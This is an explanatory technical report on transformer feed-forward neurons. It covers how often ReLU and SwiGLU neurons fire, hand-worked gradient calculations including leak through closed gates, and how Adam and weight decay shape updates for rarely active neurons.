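# How often a transformer's feed-forward neurons fire, how much gradient they receive, and what they learn

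## Feed-forward neurons and how they are trained

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly every large language model. Its attention layers carry information from one position in a text to another, and its feed-forward layers work on each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) puts their share at two-thirds in the standard design. Each feed-forward layer consists of thousands of small units called neurons, and a neuron responds strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others. Training changes a neuron mainly through the inputs it responds to. Since at least 2013, researchers have worried that neurons that seldom respond get too little training as a result.

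### Tokens, the residual stream and the neuron

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

Each token has its own running vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the model that Geva and colleagues studied) that starts out encoding the token and its position. Every layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel shared by all the model's components. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into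 a score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. It has input weights and an output vector. For each token it compares its input weights with the residual stream, arrives at a single number, its activation, and adds its output vector to the stream multiplied by that number. The whole layer is the sum over its neurons:

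FF(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … + aₙ(x)·vₙ

Here x is the layer's input vector for the token, aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is that neuron's output vector. Training changes vᵢ, but only the activation varies from token to token. Geva and colleagues interpret the formula as a memory in which each neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern and its output vector is the stored value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula and notes that a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

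### Activation functions and gates

In a plain feed-forward layer, a neuron multiplies each entry of its input x by the matching input weight and adds up the products. The sum, g, is called the gate pre-activation. It is large and positive when x points in the direction of the weights, and negative when x points away from them. An activation function then turns g into the neuron's activation. Three activation functions are relevant to this report.

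- ReLU(g) = max(0, g). Positive values pass unchanged and negative values become exactly zero.
- GELU(g) = g·Φ(g), where Φ(g) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below g.
- SiLU(g) = g·σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Many papers use the name Swish for the same function.

| g | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.03 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
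| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

The gate is open when g is above zero and closed when g is below zero. A closed gate outputs zero under ReLU and a small negative value, no lower than about −0.28, under SiLU.

Most current models use a gated layer called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has a second set of input weights. These produce a second number u from the same x, and the activation is the product SiLU(g)·u. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that a SwiGLU neuron can either add its output vector to the stream or subtract it, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it. The SwiGLU neuron adds the vector when u is positive and subtracts it when u is negative, and the two cases swap when g is slightly below zero. Gerstner and Schütze also report clear cases where the common practice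 of treating SiLU as a softened ReLU fails.

### Loss, gradient, backpropagation and the weight update

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a batch of tokens. Results often appear as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

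A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. If the gradient is 2, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. If the gradient is zero, a small change to the weight makes no difference to the loss. A ReLU neuron's weights have zero gradient on any token where its gate is closed. Small changes to its input weights leave the activation at zero, and changes to its output vector have no effect because the vector is multiplied by that zero activation.

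Backpropagation computes all these rates in one sweep. The program first runs the model forwards and keeps the intermediate values. It then works back from the loss through the layers, multiplying together the effects of each step on the next. The signal reaches a neuron's input weights by passing through its output vector and then its activation function. If any factor along that route is zero, the product is zero, and a small factor shrinks the product. The program averages the contributions from all the tokens in the batch.

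The weight update then moves every weight a short way against its gradient:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The learning rate η is small. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, used at most 0.0002 with batches of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports batches of up to 94.4 million tokens for its larger version. In practice, an optimiser such as Adam also rescales each weight's gradient according to that gradient's recent history. Training updates the weights once per batch, so each update to a neuron combines the contributions of the tokens in that batch. In a batch of a million tokens, a ReLU neuron that is open on a tenth of them receives 100,000 contributions, while one that is open on one token in 100,000 receives about ten.

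### From dying ReLUs to SwiGLU

Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, gave the first clear statement of the problem, in work on speech recognition. A ReLU unit has zero gradient whenever it is inactive, so a unit that starts out inactive on every input might never learn anything. To address this, they tested the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 and so lets a little gradient through. They trained both kinds of network on 300 hours of recorded telephone calls. With four hidden layers, the ReLU network got 23.6% of words wrong, the leaky one 23.7%, and a network with the older tanh function 25.9%. The leaky networks converged slightly faster than the ReLU networks. Maas and colleagues concluded that the zero gradient did not harm training. However, their evidence concerns the accuracy of whole networks, and a network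 can do well even if some of its units are always inactive.

Units can go idle during training, at least in image networks. In *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, Douglas and Yu (2018) trained variants of two convolutional networks. By the end of training, units in layers without skip connections were generally active on fewer than half of inputs, and on fewer still nearer the output. In their mathematical model of a single unit, dying units could also converge more slowly, whatever their initial weights. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tracked the 3,904 units of an image classifier and found that many became inactive early in training, especially at high learning rates, and few recovered.

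Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also tested whether gradient noise causes units to fall silent. Each training batch gives a slightly different gradient, but this variation doesn't affect a silent ReLU unit. When they trained small networks on this noise alone, units died about as often as in normal training. When they instead used random noise that moved every weight, including those of silent units, far fewer units stayed silent. This is consistent with the idea that noise moves a unit's weights while it is active, and the weights stop changing once it falls silent. But in their experiments units also fell silent under leaky ReLU and SiLU, where some gradient still gets through, so a total loss of gradient cannot be the only cause.

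A related concern about gradients led to gated layers. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) multiplied one linear projection of the input by the sigmoid σ of another. An earlier gate design also applied tanh to the first projection, which shrinks the gradient at every layer. Leaving that projection linear lets the gradient pass through open gates without this shrinkage, and the networks trained faster and reached lower perplexity.

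*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) brought gating into the transformer's feed-forward layer and introduced SwiGLU. To keep parameter count and computation equal, the paper compared gated layers of 2,048 neurons with plain layers of 3,072. After full training, the loss on held-out text was as follows.

| Activation function | Plain layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
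| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.636 |

The gain came almost entirely from the multiplication by u. In the plain layer, replacing ReLU with a function that lets some gradient through closed gates did not improve results, and Maas and colleagues had found much the same with leaky ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

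Large models took a few years to adopt gated variants such as SwiGLU. The original transformer used ReLU, and *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) traces the move to GELU in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2022 Le Scao and colleagues wrote that most large models still used GELU. In their own test SwiGLU did slightly better than GELU, with an average accuracy of 42.95% against 42.79%, and they recommended it for future models. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's Gemma uses the GELU version, according to *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, call SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated variant.

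Some of the newest models add limits to keep training stable. The DeepSeek-V4 models cap g at 10 and hold u between −10 and 10, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a limit of 16 in the parts of the model where outliers appeared. DeepSeek's cap on g is only an upper limit, so it doesn't affect closed gates.

Some recent models still produce exact zeros. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, uses squared ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. A successor described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) starts from the Nano model's weights and keeps its settings.

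### Activation frequency and dead neurons

The activation frequency of a neuron, written p, is the share of tokens on which its gate is open, or on which its activation exceeds some stated threshold. Maas and colleagues measured this for the last hidden layer of their speech network over 10,000 inputs. The average was 0.11, with little variation between units (a standard deviation of 0.04). Geva and colleagues instead measured the share of neurons active on each sample. Over 4,000 text samples, a typical sample activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer of their ReLU transformer. The two measures have the same average over a layer, but the share per sample doesn't show whether all neurons fire about equally often or a few fire constantly and the rest almost never.

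With ReLU, zero is a natural threshold for counting a neuron as active. SwiGLU has no obvious threshold, so a neuron can count as active by one rule and idle by another. Its activations are almost never exactly zero, and the sign of g can be misleading. With g = −1 and u = 10, the gate is closed but the activation is −2.7, much larger in magnitude than the 0.3 produced by an open gate with g = 0.5 and u = 1. Small activations also matter little. When Liu and colleagues kept only the largest 30% of activations for each token, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested.

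A dead neuron is one that never fires on a stated sample of tokens. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues define it more strictly, as a neuron that stops firing on every training example and never starts again. In practice, they checked 512 images, or 2,048 for the larger dataset. For activation functions other than ReLU, they counted any activation within 0.01 of zero as not firing.

In language models, whether a neuron looks dead depends heavily on the sample size. If tokens were independent, a neuron that fires with frequency p would stay silent for n tokens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A neuron that fires once in 10,000 tokens would then look dead about 81% of the time in a sample of 2,048 tokens, and almost never in a sample of 100,000. In real text, nearby tokens tend to be about the same subject, so the sample has to be even larger. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, over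 which even a neuron that fires once in a million tokens would fire some 33 million times.

Whether a unit counts as dead also depends on when it is measured. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) points out that ReLU units are often dead at a given training step but rarely dead for all of training. A dead unit can start firing again even though its own weights are frozen, because the layers below it keep changing its inputs.

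Activation frequency is also ambiguous in mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward layer into groups of neurons, called experts, and send each token to only a few. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 384 experts per layer and picks six for each token, plus a separate expert that handles every token. If the load is even, each of these 384 experts receives 1.6% of tokens. A neuron that is open on half of its expert's tokens is then open on 0.8% of all tokens, so its activation frequency could be given as either 50% or 0.8%.

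### The claim in three steps

The idea that frequency governs learning is really a chain of three claims.

1. Gradient reaches a neuron mainly through tokens on which its gate is open.
2. The size of a neuron's updates therefore follows its activation frequency.
3. Neurons therefore specialise unevenly, and what a neuron learns depends on how often it fires.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The claim about open gates can be derived by calculation, exactly for ReLU and approximately for SiLU. The claim about updates does not automatically follow from it. A neuron that is open on 1,000 tokens may receive a smaller update than one that is open on ten, if the first neuron's gradient contributions nearly cancel and the second's agree. The optimiser's rescaling can then narrow or widen the difference.

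Whether a shortage of gradient makes neurons specialise is an empirical question, and the direction of cause is hard to establish. A neuron that has learned to detect a rare surname will fire rarely because the surname is rare. We would therefore expect rarely firing neurons to be narrow even if a shortage of gradient did not make them so. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to follow neurons through training, or change the gradient they receive and see whether they learn something different.

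## One neuron's gradient, worked by hand

We can check with a few lines of calculus whether gradient reaches a neuron mainly through open gates. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, with one entry per output entry.

The activation scales the neuron's output vector v, so the loss changes with the activation at a rate equal to the dot product d = G·v. A larger activation on this token would lower the loss if d is negative and raise it if d is positive.

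### A plain ReLU neuron

When a ReLU neuron's gate is open, its activation rises one for one with g = w·x, and g rises with each input weight at a rate equal to the matching entry of x. Multiplying these rates together gives the gradients for one token:

- input weights w: d·x if g is above zero, and exactly zero if g is below zero
- output vector v: max(0, g)·G

The gradient of the input weights is a multiple of x, so a ReLU neuron's input weights move only along inputs for which its gate was open. Once the gate is open, the size of g doesn't affect this gradient, but the output vector's gradient is proportional to g.

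The same restriction appears in theory work on small networks. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) studies neurons early in training on examples labelled +1 or −1. Training turns a neuron's weights according to the sum of each input times its label, taken only over the examples that activate the neuron. Some neurons enter a "dead" region and stay there.

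The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has an even smaller example, the function ReLU(b − ReLU(x)) with one trainable number b. If b is negative, the outer unit's input is negative for every x, so the output is always zero and gradient descent can never change b. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), Lomeli, Douze and colleagues call these blocked updates one plausible reason why ReLU language models do worse than SiLU ones.

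Squared ReLU has the same cut-off. Its slope is 2g when g is positive and zero when g is negative (Huang and Schlag, 2024, *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*). The input weights therefore receive very little gradient when g is barely above zero, and none when it is below.

### A SwiGLU neuron

For a SwiGLU neuron, write w_g for the gate weights and w_u for the second set of input weights, usually called the up weights. With g = w_g·x, u = w_u·x and activation h = SiLU(g)·u, the same chain of rates gives three gradients:

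- up weights: d·SiLU(g)·x
- gate weights: d·SiLU′(g)·u·x
- output vector: h·G

SiLU′(g) is the slope of SiLU at g. With s(g) for the sigmoid, which the definition of SiLU writes as σ, the slope is

SiLU′(g) = s(g)·(1 + g·(1 − s(g)))

Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, derive the same two gradients for the input weights.

This example shows the gradient sizes for a neuron with two inputs. Let x = (1, 2), v = (1, −1) and G = (0.3, 0.1), so d = 0.2. Let w_u = (1, 0), so u = 1. The gate is open with gate weights (0, 1), which give g = 2, and closed with gate weights (0, −1), which give g = −2. The ReLU neuron in the comparison uses the gate weights as its only input weights.

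| Gradient | g = 2 | g = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, input weights | (0.20, 0.40) | (0, 0) |
| ReLU, output vector | (0.60, 0.20) | (0, 0) |
| SwiGLU, up weights | (0.35, 0.70) | (−0.05, −0.10) |
| SwiGLU, gate weights | (0.22, 0.44) | (−0.02, −0.04) |
| SwiGLU, output vector | (0.53, 0.18) | (−0.07, −0.02) |

A direct check confirms the entry of 0.44. Raising the second gate weight by 0.01 raises g by 0.02, h by about 0.022 and the loss by about 0.0044, which is 0.44 times 0.01.

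On the closed token, the ReLU neuron receives no gradient, while the SwiGLU neuron receives a small gradient (the leak) with the opposite sign in every row.

The neuron also passes gradient to earlier layers. Its contribution to the gradient of its input x is d·(SiLU′(g)·u·w_g + SiLU(g)·w_u), with one path through the gate and one through the up weights. *Spike No More* (2023) writes the same two paths in matrix form for a whole layer. The second path is multiplied by SiLU(g), which is negative for a closed gate. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) notes that this factor is negative on average in a neuron whose gate is usually closed. A closed SwiGLU neuron therefore still affects what earlier layers learn, unlike a closed ReLU neuron.

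### SiLU below zero

| g | SiLU(g) | SiLU′(g) | Slope of ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | undefined |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.07 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0 |
| −6 | −0.015 | −0.012 | 0 |
| −10 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 | 0 |

As g falls below zero, SiLU drops to its minimum of about −0.28 near g = −1.28, where its slope is zero, and then rises back towards zero. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) give these figures in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. They also report that the slope is highest, about 1.1, at g = 2.4 and lowest, about −0.1, at g = −2.4.

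SiLU's slopes at g and −g always add up to 1, so a slope of −0.09 at −2 means a slope of 1.09 at 2. *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (2022) uses a related symmetry to show that the rising part of SiLU outweighs the falling part.

The slope changes sign at g = −1.28. Below that point, gradient descent on the gate weights closes the gate further even when opening it would lower the loss. For example, if u = 1 and a larger activation would lower the loss, d is negative. If g is −1, the slope is positive and gradient descent raises g, which moves the gate towards opening. If g is −2, the slope is negative and gradient descent lowers g. This closes the gate further, which raises the activation from −0.24 towards zero.

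When a smaller value of SiLU(g) would lower the loss on a token, gradient descent moves g towards −1.28 from either side. Elfwing and colleagues describe the minimum there as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights, and the description fits this case. When a larger value would lower the loss, gradient descent moves g away from −1.28, which opens the gate if g is above that point and closes it further if g is below. A SwiGLU neuron whose gate is well below zero on some token therefore gets a gradient from that token, but not one that would open the gate. Opening it depends on other tokens with similar inputs, or on changes in the layers below.

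Researchers often credit SiLU's nonzero gradient for negative inputs with keeping neurons from dying. Huang and Schlag argue that the negative sign of this gradient also matters, because activation functions with a positive gradient for negative inputs do only slightly better than ReLU. Their evidence is compatible with the calculation above, but it is about whole models and doesn't show that closed neurons reopen.

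### The sign combinations of g and u

The signs of g and u give four combinations. The reversal at −1.28 splits each of the two closed-gate combinations in two, which makes six cases. The last two columns of this table give the numbers that multiply d·x in the gradients.

| g | u | Activation h | Up weights | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | 1.76 | −1.09 |
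| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| −2 | 1 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| −2 | −1 | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0.09 |

The up weights' gradient changes sign with the gate and doesn't depend on the sign of u, while the gate weights' gradient depends on both. But the sign of u has no meaning by itself. As Gerstner and Schütze observed, flipping the signs of both the up weights and the output vector leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. This flips the signs of both d and u, so their product stays the same, and so does the gate weights' gradient.

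The size of u matters as much as its sign, so the state of the gate alone doesn't determine how much a token contributes to the gradient. If u is zero, the gate weights get no gradient even when the gate is wide open. If u is 10 and g is −2, the gradient has magnitude 0.91, compared with 0.55 for an open gate with g = 2 and u = 0.5.

Trained models use closed gates. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". They ran the model on about 20 million tokens. On 67.7% of them, the gate was open and u was negative, so the neuron suppressed "again". On another 17.3%, both g and u were negative. Two negative factors give a positive activation, so the neuron promoted "again" while its gate was closed. The activations in this group were strongest where "again" was the correct or a plausible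 next word.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports a stronger intervention. Reversing the sign of the negative SiLU outputs in 2% of neurons, chosen by a Wasserstein-distance measure, raised a model's perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. This did more damage than setting the same neurons' positive outputs to zero. The negative outputs, which ReLU would set to zero, clearly matter in these neurons. However, these neurons are an unusual group, and the experiment changed the finished model rather than its training.

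### Gradient mass and the leak

A neuron's gradient mass adds up the sizes of its gradients over all tokens. For a neuron with activation frequency p, the average per token is

gradient mass per token = p × (average size on open tokens) + (1 − p) × (average size on closed tokens)

The second product is the leak, the contribution from closed tokens. For ReLU it is zero, so gradient mass is proportional to p as long as the average size on open tokens stays the same. For SwiGLU the average size on closed tokens is small, but almost every token is closed for a neuron that rarely fires, so the leak may not be negligible.

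Over a million tokens, a neuron with p = 0.1% has its gate open 1,000 times and closed 999,000 times. Suppose g is 2 on every open token and has a single value on every closed one, and d, u and the length of x have the same size throughout. The table gives the totals in units of that common size, with u = 1. Its last column gives the frequency at which open tokens and the leak would contribute equally to the gate weights.

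| g on closed tokens | Gate weights, open | Gate weights, leak | Up weights, open | Up weights, leak | Crossover frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1,090 | 90,700 | 1,760 | 238,000 | 7.7% |
| −6 | 1,090 | 12,300 | 1,760 | 14,800 | 1.1% |
| −10 | 1,090 | 408 | 1,760 | 454 | 0.04% |

With closed gates at −2, the leak into the gate weights is 83 times as large as the open-gate term. It is 11 times as large at −6 and a little over a third as large at −10. For this neuron, the two terms are equal at about g = −8.9 for the gate weights and about −8.5 for the up weights. The output vector behaves like the up weights because its gradient also contains SiLU(g).

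Real closed gates have pre-activations that vary, and the average can mislead because a few slightly negative values can leak more gradient in total than many very negative ones. If 99% of this neuron's closed tokens are at −10 and the other 1% are at −2, the leak into the gate weights is about 1,310, again larger than the open-gate term. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) found a large share of pre-activations between −5 and 0 in a trained image network, a range where the leak is strong.

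A calculation for SwiGLU doesn't carry over to models such as Gemma that use the GELU version, because GELU returns to zero much faster than SiLU. For the same neuron, the crossover with GELU is at about −3.8.

Open tokens don't all contribute the same amount of gradient. If g and u are both 2, the up weights get 1.76 units and the output vector gets 3.5. If both are 10, the up weights get 10 and the output vector gets 100. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PowLU* that SwiGLU behaves roughly like a square for large positive inputs, so both its output and its slope keep growing. Fishman and colleagues show that a neuron's gate and up weights can align during long training, which makes g and u large together.

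Strong openings can therefore make up for a low frequency. In two small SwiGLU models, *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* found that only 2.7% and 5.0% of gate values were above 0.88, but these accounted for 49% and 55% of the total squared activation. The gradient of the output vector is proportional to the activation, so those few values should strongly affect how that vector changes.

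### When leak gradients cancel

Gradient mass ignores direction, so a neuron whose gradients cancel can have a large gradient mass and hardly move.

The leak is especially likely to cancel because the closed tokens' inputs point in many directions, and d is positive on some and negative on others. The open tokens of a rarely firing neuron tend to be similar, since they all match its gate weights, while its closed tokens are nearly everything else in the training text, including other subjects, other languages and punctuation.

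The sum of many equal-sized gradients pointing in random directions grows with the square root of their number. For the neuron with p = 0.1% and closed gates at −2, the 999,000 leak gradients into the gate weights would then add up to about 91 units instead of 90,700. The 1,000 open-gate gradients would add up to 1,090 if they all agreed. In that case, the leak would have 83 times the mass of the open-gate gradients but one-twelfth of their effect on the update.

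Both assumptions are extreme. Open-gate gradients can also point in different directions, and if their directions were random, they would sum to only 34 units, less than the leak. Leak gradients aren't fully independent either, because neighbouring tokens in a document have similar inputs. If leak gradients came in runs of 100 near-identical ones, their random sum would be ten times larger, about 907 units, almost as large as the open-gate term.

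If each leak gradient had a component in a shared direction equal to 1.2% of its size, those components would add up to as much as the open-gate term. With closed gates at −6, each component would need to be about 9% of its gradient's size.

Such a direction could plausibly come from a few residual-stream dimensions that are large at every token, which *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) had to correct for in its measurements. Gradients for the input weights are multiples of the input, so they have large entries in the same dimensions unless the layer's normalisation removes them. If d also tends to have one sign on closed tokens, these entries accumulate instead of cancelling.

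Dam and Gopalakrishnan also show that small closed-gate values can add up to a large effect, though in the model's output rather than its gradients. In ten gated models, where 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token, they measured damping, which is how much the presence of the previous layer's contribution reduces what a layer writes along that contribution. Most of the damping came from closed neurons whose output vectors point along their up weights. When they set the closed-gate values in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B to zero, the damping fell from 0.497 to −0.032. Each value is tiny, but their effects add up in the same direction because the neurons share this geometric arrangement. The leak could behave differently, because it is a sum over many tokens for one neuron rather than over many neurons at one token.

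A ReLU neuron receives gradient only through open gates. For a SwiGLU neuron, this is an approximation that requires the closed-gate gradients to sum to a smaller vector than the open-gate gradients. They do if the closed gates are far enough below zero, given how often the neuron fires, or if gradients from unrelated tokens mostly cancel.

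## From gradient to weight change: batch size, Adam and weight decay

A neuron's gradients add up over a batch, and the optimiser turns the total into a change in the weights. Under plain gradient descent, the change is proportional to the gradient. Adam and its successors rescale the gradient first, so a neuron with a small gradient can still receive a large update.

### Active tokens in a batch

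This table shows how many active tokens a ReLU neuron has per training step when a batch holds one million tokens.

| Activation frequency | Average active tokens per step | Steps with none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | practically never |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | practically never |
| One in a million | 1 | 37% |

The 37% figure holds if tokens are independent. In real text, the tokens that activate a rare neuron cluster, so more than 37% of steps have none. Larger batches make such steps less common. With the largest batch DeepSeek reports for V4, 94.4 million tokens, a neuron that fires on one token in a million averages about 94 active tokens per step.

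A ReLU neuron's expected gradient is p times its average gradient on open tokens, whatever the batch size. A larger batch makes each step's gradient a better estimate of that expectation.

### How AdamW rescales a gradient

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, keeps two running averages for every weight. One, M, averages the weight's recent batch gradients. The other, S, averages their squares and is called the second moment. AdamW is the version with a separate weight-decay term. For a weight θ with batch gradient q, each step computes

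M ← β₁·M + (1 − β₁)·q

S ← β₂·S + (1 − β₂)·q²

θ ← θ − η·M/(√S + ε) − η·λ·θ

The formulas leave out a correction that matters only early in training. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Kingma and Ba suggested 0.9 and 0.999, but language-model training often uses 0.95 for β₂. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay.

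Multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a constant multiplies both M and √S by that constant, so it cancels in Adam's ratio M/√S. If a neuron is active in every batch, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, p, acts as such a constant. The weights of a neuron active on 0.1% of tokens can therefore change as fast as those of a neuron active on 10%.

How far Adam moves a weight depends on how consistent the weight's gradients are. If q has the same sign at every step, M/√S is close to 1 in size and the weight moves by about one learning rate, η. If the sign keeps changing, M averages out towards zero but S does not, so the weight moves less. Kingma and Ba call M/√S a signal-to-noise ratio.

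Suppose a weight's gradients on active tokens have an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, so they only slightly favour one direction. This table shows the average movement in that direction per step.

| Activation frequency | Plain gradient descent (relative) | Adam (learning rates) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.84 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.05 |

The gap between the most and least active neurons shrinks from a factor of 100,000 to about 20. The one-in-a-million neuron still gets updates of about a quarter of the learning rate, but they are mostly noise.

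### One event after a long silence

If a neuron fires even more rarely, both running averages can decay almost to zero before its next active token. With β₂ = 0.95, S falls below 5% of its value after about 60 steps without a gradient. In batches of a million tokens, this happens only to ReLU neurons that fire less than once in 60 million tokens.

Suppose one event then gives the weight a gradient q. M becomes 0.1q and S becomes 0.05q², so the weight moves by 0.1/√0.05 = 0.447 learning rates. It keeps moving afterwards, because M doesn't vanish at once. At each later step M shrinks by a factor of 0.9 and √S by a factor of √0.95, so each movement is 0.923 times the one before. The total is

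0.447 / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 5.8 learning rates

About nine-tenths of this happens within 29 steps. The size of q cancels, so a weak event moves the weight as far as a strong one. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) proves more generally that, when gradients are sparse, Adam's updates between one nonzero gradient and the next have a bounded sum.

For example, a neuron that fires once in 100 million tokens fires once every 100 steps, and each firing moves its weights by 5.8 times the learning rate. If a neuron fires on 10% of tokens and its gradients are consistent, its weights move by 100 times the learning rate over the same 100 steps. The rare neuron fires ten million times less often, but its weights move only 17 times more slowly. Under plain gradient descent, with gradients of equal size on each active token, they would move ten million times more slowly.

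How far a weight moves also depends on the spacing of events. A hundred events that all push a weight in the same direction move it by 580 times the learning rate if they are far apart, but by only 5.8 times the learning rate if they all fall in one batch and no others follow.

A SwiGLU neuron receives some gradient at every step, even from tokens where its gate is closed, and this keeps S from decaying to zero. The next table assumes a batch of a million tokens in which the gate is open on only one, with g = 2. It also assumes that the gradients from the other tokens have random signs, and that every factor in the gradient except the slope of SiLU has the same size on all tokens.

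| Closed gates | Movement of a gate weight from one event (learning rates) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.8 |
| SwiGLU, g = −10 | 2.4 |
| SwiGLU, g = −6 | 0.09 |
| SwiGLU, g = −2 | 0.01 |

With closed gates at −2, the event contributes 1.09 units and the leak about 91, so Adam divides the event's gradient by a √S that comes almost entirely from the leak. The large response to isolated events therefore occurs mainly in ReLU neurons and in SwiGLU neurons whose gates are very far below zero. This calculation relies on simple assumptions, and real leak gradients may be smaller or more correlated.

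If the leak has a consistent direction, Adam can also amplify it between events. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analysed a similar situation in the output layer, where each vocabulary token has its own score. A rare token's score gets a small downward push in every batch without the token and a large upward push when the token appears. The upward push raises S, which partly reduces the push's own effect. The downward pushes then grow as S decays.

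As a result, the model settles on too low a probability for the rare token. Kar solved the case of evenly spaced appearances for RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without the running average M. With β₂ = 0.95, a token that appears every 20 steps ends up with about 77% of its true probability, and one that appears every 100 steps with about 22%. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks both kinds of push equally. Random spacing makes the bias worse. In one simulation where Kar's formula predicts 22%, the token ended up with about 3%. Plain gradient descent showed almost no bias.

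Kar's result is about output scores, not hidden neurons, but a leak with a steady direction would produce the same pattern of many small pushes and a few large ones.

### When ε matters

*Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) leaves ε out of its analysis because ε is usually very small. This is reasonable for weights that receive a sizeable gradient in every batch, but it may not be for a ReLU neuron that rarely fires, because averaging over a million tokens divides the gradient from a single active token by a million.

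With Kingma and Ba's default of ε = 10⁻⁸, an isolated event has these effects.

| Gradient on the active token | Total movement (learning rates) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Once √S is well below ε, Adam divides by a constant and behaves like plain gradient descent with momentum. The size of the gradient and p then matter again. Kar used a much smaller ε of 10⁻¹² in simulations of rare tokens.

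### Weight decay on inactive neurons

The term η·λ·θ shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step, whether or not the weight has a gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0002, this decay removes 0.002% of a weight's value per step, which halves a weight with no gradient in about 35,000 steps.

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW because common implementations of Adam added the decay term λθ to the gradient instead of applying it separately. In those versions Adam rescales the decay too, so weights with small gradients shrink relatively faster. The extreme case is a silent ReLU neuron. Once its past gradients have faded from Adam's running averages, λθ is its whole gradient, and Adam rescales it to a full learning rate per step. At a learning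 rate of 0.0002, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 100 steps. AdamW shrinks the weights of rarely firing neurons much more slowly.

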